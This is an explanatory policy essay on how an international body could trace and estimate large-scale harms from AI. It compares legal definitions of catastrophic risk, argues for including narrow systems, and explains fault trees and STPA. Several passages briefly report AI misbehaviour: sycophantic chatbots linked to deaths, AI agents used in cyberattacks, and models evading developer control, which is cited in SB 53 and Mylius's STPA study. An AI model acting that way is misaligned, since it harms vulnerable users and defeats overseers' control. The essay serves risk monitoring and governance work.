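# How an international body could identify the ways AI systems cause large-scale harm

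## What monitoring AI for large-scale harm involves

Monitoring AI for large-scale harm means finding out how AI systems could hurt very many people or damage systems that many people depend on, and telling those who can act on it. Two international efforts already do part of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report) reviews the evidence on the most capable AI systems and their risks. Governments started it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, excluding military uses.

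Suppose a criminal group gives an AI agent, a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, the task of breaking into a water company's computers. The same agent could book flights or do the accounts. Malicious actors and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist in real cyberattacks, according to company security analyses reviewed in the second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

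The other case is hypothetical. Six hundred hospitals in twenty countries buy the same AI model, which can only check prescriptions. An update makes the model misread one unit of measurement, so it stops flagging overdoses of one drug at all six hundred hospitals on the same morning.

The agent is an example of general-purpose AI, which the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines as AI that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The prescription checker is narrow AI (or task-specific AI), built for one task or domain. In both cases, a chain of steps leads from the AI system to the people harmed. This chain is called the harm pathway, or by some writers the "vector of harm". In the hospitals, the update causes a missing alert, a pharmacist who has come to rely on the alert doesn't catch the overdose, and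 a patient takes it. A pharmacist who checks anyway breaks the chain, so a monitor needs to know every step, not just the first and last.

A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The faulty update is a hazard until it hurts a patient. These definitions follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades actual harm by severity as an incident, serious incident or disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or serious hazard. The OECD's article *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

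*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Two databases can therefore report very different numbers of incidents from the same set of events.

### What "large-scale" can mean

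The scale of a harm depends on how many people die or are injured, how much money is lost, what services are lost, and how far the damage spreads. Large-scale harm can be acute, meaning that it comes from one event, such as the hospital failure, or cumulative, meaning that it adds up over time from many smaller harms that may each go unnoticed.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, asks developers to consider whether a risk grows with the number of users, whether it can unfold faster than anyone can respond, whether it can set off other risks, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and whether a few actors could cause it. A risk can have some of these features without the others. The hospital failure, for example, is fast and widespread, but the supplier can undo the update in an afternoon. Undoing it doesn't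 help the patients already injured.

Lawmakers have had to pick something more definite. In California's SB 53, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text, the central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion, with all of the harm "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of these things:

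- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A "frontier model" here is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The prescription checker does not meet this definition, however many patients it injures. The water company attack might not be covered either, because the condition about human oversight would not be met if the criminals supervised the agent closely.

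New York reached the same wording as California by amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, along with its "single incident" requirement. The law therefore requires about half as many victims as before, but they must all be harmed in the same incident. Under the earlier wording, a lawyer could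 have argued that a hundred separate deaths together met the threshold, provided they involved a weapon or conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses that build on the model. The 2026 amendments to the Act kept this definition, according to the consolidated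 text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

The same article sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". The death of one person can qualify, and the term applies to any AI system, including narrow ones.

| Law and term | People | Money | One incident required? | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Foundation models above 10^26 operations |
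| RAISE Act as first signed, critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages | No such wording in the earlier print | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and models distilled from them |
| RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No | The most capable general-purpose models |
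| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm" to property, no figure | Yes | Any AI system |

### Harm that never arrives as one event

A threshold that counts the victims of a single incident works well for acute harm but cannot detect cumulative harm, however large the total. If N people use a system and each has a probability p of suffering serious harm from it in a given year, the expected number of victims that year is N × p. According to the UN Panel, over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Suppose that one user in ten million dies or suffers serious injury each year because of something a chatbot told them. That would be about 100 people a year, each in a separate incident, or about twice California's threshold of 50. The total would exceed 50 at any rate above one in twenty million.

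The rate here is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one, but this type of harm is real. The Panel's report for the United Nations links sycophantic behaviour, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's beliefs whether or not they are true, to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths.

Legislators have decent reasons to write a statute around single events. A company can plan against a definite catastrophe, and a court can ask whether the company's model contributed to it. Deaths that come one at a time are hard to tell apart from deaths that would have happened anyway, and product liability and consumer law already address individual injuries. SB 53 also attaches duties and fines to its definition, so legislators had reason to keep it narrow. A monitoring body has little reason to adopt the same limit, because it imposes no fines and is most useful for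 detecting harms that nobody can see until many cases are added up.

Scale can also be defined without reference to a single event. The EU's AI Act uses the term "widespread infringement" for breaches of EU law protecting individuals that harm people's collective interests across several member states. One version of the definition applies only when the same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three states at the same time. Scale here depends on how widely a practice spreads, but the practice must be unlawful, and a good deal of cumulative harm might come from lawful practices.

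California's definition of harm may also be slow to change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk".

### How monitoring differs from regulation, verification and emergency response

In the hospital example, a monitor finds out that six hundred hospitals depend on one model, works out what would happen if it failed, and tells health ministries. A regulator can order the supplier to test updates before releasing them, and punish it if it does not. Verification would apply if states had agreed, for example, to keep such models off the market until they passed a common test. Inspectors would then check whether each state was complying. Emergency response begins on the morning the model fails,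 when somebody has to contact six hundred pharmacies by noon.

The UN Panel's task is monitoring. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as an early-warning system that will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. American states separate monitoring from these other tasks less strictly. California's reports of safety incidents go to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can also make rules.

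Separating monitoring from enforcement has two main advantages. A company has less to fear from admitting a near miss to a body that cannot fine it. A monitor can also usefully report that a harm has perhaps a one in ten chance of happening, whereas a regulator needs proof of a breach before it can penalise anyone. However, a body without powers cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, so a monitor probably needs some link to an authority that can.

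### The steps of monitoring

The work has an order, though in practice people will go back and forth between the steps.

1. Choose the systems. Nobody can watch every model in use. For the prescription checker, the clue is that so many hospitals share one supplier.
2. Trace the pathways, link by link, from the system to the people it could harm, and note where somebody could still stop the process.
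3. Gather evidence on each link: tests of the model, records of how people use it, reports of incidents and near misses.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of these two things.
5. Inform those who can act, in a form they can use and early enough to matter.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice do something similar for their own models. According to the safety chapter in *AI Act Documents*, they list possible risks and write scenarios for them, collect background information, test the model, and then do "risk modelling", a structured process for "specifying pathways" by which the risk might materialise. They also estimate the risk's probability and severity. The estimate may be a single word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. The parts of the analysis may overlap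 and repeat, and developers keep monitoring the model after its release.

A developer does not have to choose what to watch, because it starts with its own model, and it can decide for itself whether to go ahead with that model. An international monitor needs more than expertise in testing models, because it must first choose which of thousands of other people's systems to watch and, at the end, try to persuade somebody else to act.

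### Why the task is international

The Panel estimates in its report for the United Nations that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. AI use is spread much more widely, though unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

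The developer of an AI system and the people the system harms are therefore often in different countries. The developer's state is better placed to examine the model, but the injuries occur in the state where the patients live, so each state may have only part of the evidence needed to recognise the problem.

Harm also crosses borders more easily than legal powers do. A cyberattack that begins in one country can pass through servers in a second and shut down hospitals in a third. An infectious disease can spread beyond the country where it was designed. By contrast, the RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of impact on the EU market.

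Cumulative harm is another reason to pool records across countries. At the earlier illustrative rate of one serious harm a year for every ten million users, a country with five million users would expect one case every two years, too few for its health ministry to see a pattern. Two hundred such countries would together expect a hundred cases a year, and an analyst with the pooled records might well notice them.

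The argument for an international body is weaker when one country builds and uses a system itself, such as software that decides its welfare claims. A national body can examine the system and interview the people it has harmed, while an international body would mostly compare findings from different countries.

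## Whether to include narrow systems

A monitor has to decide whether to include narrow AI before it can choose which systems to watch. Most international work so far has given narrow AI little attention, so a model that misread prescriptions in six hundred hospitals would probably be covered only briefly. The governments that began this work intended a slightly broader scope.

### How narrow AI moved to the margins

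Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* in November 2023. The declaration, published by the UK government, places "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The governments defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". General-purpose models had to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, and narrow systems apparently did too. The governments were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

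This wording includes narrow systems based on how powerful they are. It would exclude a crude model that wrongly stops benefits for a million people, because that model is not at the frontier of any field.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper prepared for the same summit and not a statement of policy, had a tighter scope. It defined frontier AI as general-purpose models only, leaving out "powerful narrow AI" such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which generates images. The only reason it gave was that these systems cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks, which is what "narrow" means, and it did not weigh their risks in excluding them.

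The Safety Report has the same scope as the discussion paper. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave three reasons for focusing on general-purpose AI: the team had little time, progress was fastest there, and researchers understood its risks least. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave only the last two. Both acknowledge that narrow AI "can pose significant risks", with biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations as examples, and both use evidence about narrow systems where it helps.

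In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope again, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of general-purpose capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. To support the change they quote the Bletchley Declaration on the risks at the frontier, but the quotation stops before the words about narrow AI. Other groups have since borrowed the definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, follows the Safety Report and excludes self-driving cars.

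The UN Panel had more freedom to choose its scope. Its mandate, Resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), calls for assessments of the opportunities, risks and impacts of "artificial intelligence" without distinguishing narrow from general systems. The Panel made that distinction itself in its first assessment (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*, July 2026), whose main topic is general-purpose systems. The report also defines task-specific AI and credits it with some "measurable benefits" where the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions deploy it deliberately.

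Narrow systems appear elsewhere in the United Nations report. Its examples of benefits include AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers now use these predictions. A passage on elections concerns a presidential race in which a social media platform reportedly recommended material favouring one candidate to test accounts several times as often as material favouring an opponent, which the platform disputes. The Panel also plans briefs on financial markets and on legal and judicial systems, where narrow AI is common. Narrow systems are therefore peripheral to the Panel's work only because of its own editorial judgement, and it could decide differently next year.

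The Panel has no choice about military AI, which its mandate excludes. Negotiators tightened this restriction during the summer of 2025. An early draft of the resolution, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June applied the words to the resolution itself. The draft of 17 July extended them to everything the Panel does, and the final text kept that version. The Panel concludes that even chemical and biological misuse falls outside its mandate insofar as it concerns the military domain, so it can consider a private group's misuse of a biological tool but not an army's.

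The UN General Assembly deals with military AI separately from civilian AI. Its December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. A system with both civilian and military users falls partly under the military process and partly under the civilian one.

### Europe started from the other side

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. Software for ranking job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model with no particular purpose did not fit any of the categories, and lawmakers spent the next two and a half years arguing over whether and how to cover such models. The member states put general-purpose AI into their version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament added duties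 for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. A compromise in December 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate chapter, with extra duties for the most capable.

In Brussels, narrow systems were included from the start, and someone had to argue for including general ones. The difference probably comes from what each group was trying to do.

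The Commission was extending product-safety law, which deals with what can go wrong when people use a product as intended. The governments at Bletchley were worried about capabilities the newest models might turn out to have.

Halstead pointed out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research group GovAI, that even with both kinds of rule, the Act largely misses biological tools. These are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design things like proteins and genomes. The Act's list of high-risk uses depends on what the developer intends, so it doesn't cover a tool built for vaccine research that could also help someone make a weapon. Many of the tools are also too specialised to count as general-purpose. Covering them would take an amendment to the Act.

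### The case for leaving narrow systems out

A great many narrow systems are in use, in medicine, advertising, banking and almost every other field. The UN Panel has 40 members, who produce one main report a year with secretariat support from "existing resources". If they tried to follow car software, credit scoring and chatbots at once, they would probably learn little about any of them.

This is a good argument for a short list, but not for choosing the systems on it by generality. A rule based on generality would include a leading image generator and exclude the hospital model, regardless of how much harm each could do. Defenders of the rule can fairly answer that an expert can recognise a general-purpose model in minutes, while working out a system's potential for harm may take weeks.

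They can also point out that general-purpose models keep rapidly gaining abilities that nobody has studied yet. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the most uncertain risks because careful analysis is most useful there. This argument supports leaving out a welfare-fraud model, since one built this year may not differ much from one built ten years ago. It fits biological tools poorly. Halstead described their progress as extraordinary and found no published assessments of their risks, although researchers had already studied how chatbots affect the risk of a biological attack. If the least studied risks should come first, these tools had a strong claim to be included. Researchers have since begun to score them.

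Another reason to exclude narrow systems is that sector regulators already oversee many of them. Medical agencies check diagnostic software, financial supervisors watch trading systems, and transport authorities investigate crashes. These regulators can demand records, and an experienced drug safety specialist will understand a prescription checker sooner than a panel of AI researchers would. But a national regulator may not realise how many hospitals abroad depend on the same supplier. Some systems have no regulator at all, or are regulated by the body that uses them, as when a welfare ministry runs its own fraud model. It seems sensible for an international monitor to ask the sector regulator first, and to investigate for itself only where there is no independent regulator or the problem crosses borders.

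One objection to including narrow systems is that they are often safer than general-purpose ones. A clinic that wants help with X-rays can buy a model that only reads X-rays. The model cannot write malware, and the clinic can test it thoroughly on its one task. The interim report of 2024 lists restricting a general-purpose system to a specific use as a way to reduce unforeseen failures and malicious use. If a monitor put narrow products on a watch list, worried buyers might choose a general-purpose chatbot instead, which would often be riskier.

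That would be a real drawback, and a mention in a UN report could easily deter a hospital from buying a system. However, restricting a system to one task removes only the dangers of the other tasks. The system can still be dangerous if its one task is risky, such as designing proteins or deciding who loses their income.

### The case for bringing them in

Some narrow systems might cause severe harm despite having no general abilities. The usual worry about chatbots is that they help unskilled people do what experts can already do. According to Halstead, some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. But Halstead also says that most of these tools pose limited risks, that a biological attack is possible without any of them, and that novices were unlikely to use them successfully, which weakens the case for including narrow systems.

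A defender of the general-purpose scope could go further and argue that a specialised tool becomes widely dangerous only when an AI agent can operate it for a novice, so anyone monitoring agents will detect the danger in advance. I think this is that side's best reply.

However, it fails because skilled people can use a tool without the agent, and because judging what an agent could do with a tool requires knowing what the tool can do.

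The second argument for inclusion is that narrow systems are already hurting people, while some of the most discussed risks from general-purpose systems have not yet materialised. The examples in the Safety Report's introduction, such as biased hiring and car crashes, come from systems the report does not cover. Sceptics reply that journalists, courts and auditors found such cases without an international panel, so another observer would add little. They are partly right, which is a reason to devote less work to narrow systems, perhaps an occasional brief rather than the chapter a new class of model would get. But courts and auditors usually arrive after the damage and look at one country. An international body is well placed to compare a dozen countries that use similar software before another country buys it.

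It is also hard to say which systems are narrow. British officials listed the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow AI in 2023, but the interim Safety Report listed it as general-purpose in 2024, and the 2026 edition still does. AlphaFold also moved from narrow to general-purpose, although the later reports refer to a newer version, AlphaFold 3. Bengio and colleagues explain that models which predict structures for diverse classes of molecules count as general-purpose because people can adapt them to many tasks. On that reading, quite a few biological tools are already within the Safety Report's scope. Halstead thought it unclear whether the EU's definition would cover them.

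Whether a system counts as general-purpose can also depend on what it was built from. Under the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after somebody adapts it to a narrower job, and any system built on it counts as general-purpose too. Suppose the supplier made two versions of the prescription checker, one by adapting a language model and the other by training a model from scratch on pharmacy records. Both misread the same unit and injure the same patients, but only the adapted one counts as general-purpose.

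A monitor could settle the hard cases in any definition by publishing a list of which systems to include, but it would need a reason for each entry. If that reason is usually how much harm the system could do, the monitor might as well use potential harm as its rule from the start.

### Why training compute is a poor filter for narrow models

Lawmakers often sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many neural networks, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of data items it processes during training, counting repeats.

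Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. The aim was to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

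Compute is a reasonable shortcut for language models. According to the UK government paper, a model's skill at predicting the next word improves predictably with compute, and its average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably too. Developers know the compute figure before they release the model, and it leaves little room for dispute. But performance on a specific real-world problem is much harder to predict, according to the same paper. A narrow model works on only one such problem, so predictions of average performance over many tasks don't help a monitor assess it.

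A hypothetical welfare-fraud model has a million adjustable values, and a ministry trains it by going through ten million records ten times. Training would take an estimated 6 × 10^6 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^14, FLOP, about one seventeen-billionth of the EU's threshold. The ministry could still use the model to score ten million people and wrongly cut off many of them. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover ordinary student projects in image recognition. Training compute doesn't measure what the harm depends on, which is how many people the ministry scores, what happens to those the model flags, and whether they can appeal.

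The filter can also catch large narrow models that are harmless. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow for this when addressing the earlier question of which models are general-purpose. They use an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP together with an ability to generate language or certain kinds of images, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported. Even above that figure, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images does not qualify, according to the law firm Freshfields. Weather models are also likely to be excluded, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. These exclusions are consistent with the Act's purpose, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes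 the thresholds as predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But a threshold chosen partly to predict generality is of little use for finding dangerous narrow systems.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for one kind of narrow model. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The reports had to describe the developers' plans, their efforts to find dangerous capabilities and their protection against theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

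The order's lower threshold was an improvement, since no biological tool that Halstead knew of came near the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the order's threshold still covered very few tools. Halstead suggests in one place that it may have applied to a single existing model and in another that three appeared to exceed it. Biological tools differ from one another much more than language models do, so Halstead expected compute to be a less reliable guide to their risk. A compute threshold would miss a small tool with a dangerous function but cover a large, harmless one. The order was right to choose a field first and then set a threshold for it. A monitor could do the same, as long as it uses the threshold to select models for examination and never to rule them out.

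### Four rules and six systems

The table applies four possible scope rules to six systems. The generality rule follows the Safety Report's definition. The compute rule uses 10^25 FLOP but omits the EU's requirement of generality. The intended-use rule follows the EU's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, creditworthiness and public benefits. The last rule covers any system with a plausible pathway to large-scale harm, acute or cumulative.

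| System | Generality | Compute above 10^25 | Intended use | Potential for large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only when somebody deploys it for a listed use | Yes |
| Protein-design tool | Depends on how many tasks it can do | No for the tools Halstead knew of | No | Some tools |
| Trading algorithm | No | Very unlikely | No | Yes, if it trades in large volumes or many firms use similar ones |
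| Social media recommender | No | Probably not, but companies rarely publish the figure | No for an ordinary feed | Yes, on a large platform |
| Welfare-fraud model | No, unless built on a general-purpose model | No | Yes, if it helps decide who loses benefits | Yes, if a whole country uses it |
| Military targeting system | Usually no | Unknown | No, because the Act exempts purely military systems | Yes, but the UN Panel may not examine it |

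A rule based on generality would exclude the trading algorithm, the recommender and most welfare models, and it is unclear whether it would cover protein design. A rule based on compute would exclude nearly everything except the chatbot. A rule based on intended use is the only one of the three narrower rules that would reliably cover the welfare model, but it would miss harm that no developer intends and any use that lawmakers did not think to list. Combining all three would still leave out the trading algorithm, the recommender and many biological tools.

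The harm rule covers all six systems in principle, but it is somewhat circular, since a monitor has to study a system's harm pathways to find out whether it should study them. It is also easier to evade than a compute threshold. A government can argue at length that its own welfare software could never harm many people, but it has little room to dispute whether a system exceeds 10^25 operations. The rule also covers the targeting system, which the UN Panel cannot act on. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during its 2027–28 session, though states that keep such systems secret have little reason to let scientists examine them.

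The main drawback of including narrow systems is the staff time it takes. Suppose governments, researchers and companies nominate 20,000 systems, of which 100 could cause large-scale harm. Screening each one for ten minutes takes about two person-years. Even if the screening catches 90 of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 19,900, that adds 398 harmless systems. Of the 488 systems sent to full review, fewer than one in five could cause large-scale harm. At three weeks each, the reviews take about 33 person-years. These figures are invented, but any rule that starts with a huge number of mostly harmless systems will have the same problem.

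A monitor can reduce its workload by looking only at narrow systems that already reach a very large number of people or that work in a field where one misuse could be catastrophic, such as biology. Suppose this reduces the 20,000 nominations to 2,000, which still include 80 of the 100 dangerous systems. The same screening then sends about 110 systems to full review, which takes seven or eight person-years. But the monitor misses 28 dangerous systems instead of 10.

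That trade-off seems worthwhile for a body of the UN Panel's size. The most capable general-purpose models can go on the list automatically, because their compute and generality make them easy to identify. Narrow systems would need to qualify through their reach or their field, and sector regulators could nominate others that they cannot handle alone. The prescription checker would qualify once enough hospitals used it, but a single clinic's X-ray reader would not and could be left to existing medical device inspectors.

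## How to trace and estimate a harm pathway

Once a system is on the watch list, the monitor has to work out how that system could hurt people. Several groups have published long lists of AI risks, and it makes sense to start with those.

### What a list of risks can do

The largest list of AI risks is probably the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from other people's frameworks. By March 2026 it held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; human–computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system failures and limitations.

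The MIT AI Risk Repository started with about 770 entries in August 2024, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). It grew because the team added more documents, many of which describe the same risks in different words, so the number of entries does not measure danger.

The repository is most useful as a checklist. The average framework in it covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, so a monitor that relied on a single framework would probably overlook many risks. But Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single sector or a very specific AI tool, so the repository probably misses much of the writing on narrow systems. They suggest that people working in a field such as medical diagnostics also use that field's own lists.

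The AI Standards Lab, which writes material for safety standards, catalogues "risk sources" in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024). A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, such as poor quality control when collecting training data. The group also lists measures against these risks and warns that some measures create risks themselves. For example, automated content moderation can suppress harmless posts featuring women. The catalogue is mainly for general-purpose AI, but some entries also apply to narrower systems.

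Neither list describes pathways. Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. Gipiškis and colleagues leave that analysis to the people using their catalogue. A health ministry that looked up "overreliance" would learn that people can trust AI too much, but not what has to happen before patients are hurt, in what order, or that trying an update at ten hospitals first could prevent most of the injuries.

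### The links of a pathway

A pathway to large-scale harm usually has seven links. For the prescription checker they are:

1. The system and its capability. The model reads prescriptions and flags overdoses, and after the update it misreads one unit.
2. Access. Six hundred hospitals use the model, and the supplier can change it at all of them at once.
3. The trigger. Here it is a malfunction, the faulty update.
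4. Exposure. Some patients at those hospitals have prescriptions for the affected drug, and a few of the doses are wrong.
5. Failed safeguards. The supplier's tests miss the fault, and so do the pharmacists.
6. Harm. Patients take overdoses.
7. Spread. The same thing happens in twenty countries before anyone connects the cases.

The trigger can also be misuse, as when criminals use an agent to attack a water company, or ordinary use. Ordinary use is the easiest to overlook because nothing malfunctions and nobody intends harm. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may be working much as its developer designed it to. The links may also come in a different order, since a dangerous model can spread to thousands of computers before it hurts anyone.

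The first link covers both what a system does well and what it does badly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining both, along with cases where a system is skilled enough to be given an important job but flawed enough to fail at it. The prescription checker is such a case, since people rely on it only because it has been right for years.

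A test of a model's abilities provides evidence about only the first link in the pathway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, argues that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A high score on a hacking test does not show who will use the model, whom they will attack or how well the victims will defend themselves.

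Writing out the links also shows who could interrupt the pathway. The supplier could release updates in stages, a hospital could keep the old version ready, and a regulator could require random manual checks. Staged releases protect every hospital, not just the one where a vigilant pharmacist works.

### Searching forwards and backwards

An analyst can search for pathways forward or backward. A forward search starts with a system and follows what could happen next. Starting from the prescription checker, an analyst would find missed overdoses and false alarms that delay urgent treatment. A backward search starts with a feared outcome, such as hundreds of poisonings in many countries on one day, and looks for possible causes. It might lead to the prescription checker, a shared drug database or a cause unrelated to AI, such as a mislabelled batch of pills.

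Wisakanto and colleagues search forward from AI systems to the harms they could cause, and backward from harms to their possible causes. A monitor should do both, because a forward search misses dangers in systems that nobody put on the watch list, and a backward search can find those dangers only if somebody has already thought of the outcome.

Engineers have more formal versions of both. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of these versions to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident.

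An event tree works forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes. The analyst lists the safeguards in the order in which they act and gives the probability that each one works. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a supplier releases a faulty update. There is a 70% chance that a trial at ten hospitals reveals the fault, in which case few patients suffer. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that pharmacists notice the fault within an hour. The tree then has three outcomes: a 70% chance of a small accident, a 15% chance of a moderate one and a 15% chance of a large one.

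Event trees work well when the safeguards and their order are fixed, but poorly against an opponent who adapts. If the water company blocks the criminals' agent, the agent may try another route that the analyst didn't think of and so didn't include in the tree.

A fault tree works backward from a harm to its causes. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down, joining causes with AND where all of them must happen and OR where any one is enough. For patients to take overdoses at many hospitals, doctors must prescribe them AND the model must miss them AND pharmacists must miss them. The model might miss them because of a bad update OR an error in the drug database. If two causes A and B are independent, the probability of both is P(A) × P(B), and the probability of at least one is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). With a 10% chance of a bad update and an independent 20% chance of a database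 error, the model has a 28% chance of missing the overdoses.

The tree also yields the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. A set with only one failure deserves immediate attention, because that failure alone can cause the outcome.

Fault trees suit machines whose parts have known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in the same way. A monitor can still include the whole model in the tree as a single part. The tree will miss any failure that nobody lists, and it helps little when harm comes from ordinary use without any failure.

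The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to examine how software, physical parts and people interact, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recounts. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works.

The analyst starts by listing the losses to prevent and diagramming who controls what and what feedback they get. In the hospital case, the regulator oversees the supplier, the supplier changes the model, and the model's alerts guide the pharmacist. For each control action, the analyst then considers whether it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. This produces a list of unsafe control actions and their possible causes, but not their probabilities.

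An STPA of the prescription checker might reveal that hospitals tell the supplier about false alarms but never about missed overdoses, so the supplier cannot learn that its update is injuring people. A fault tree could easily leave this out because no part is broken.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published scenario in which a developer tries to keep an AI system from evading its controls. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, but one analyst's work on one scenario can't establish how often the method does better.

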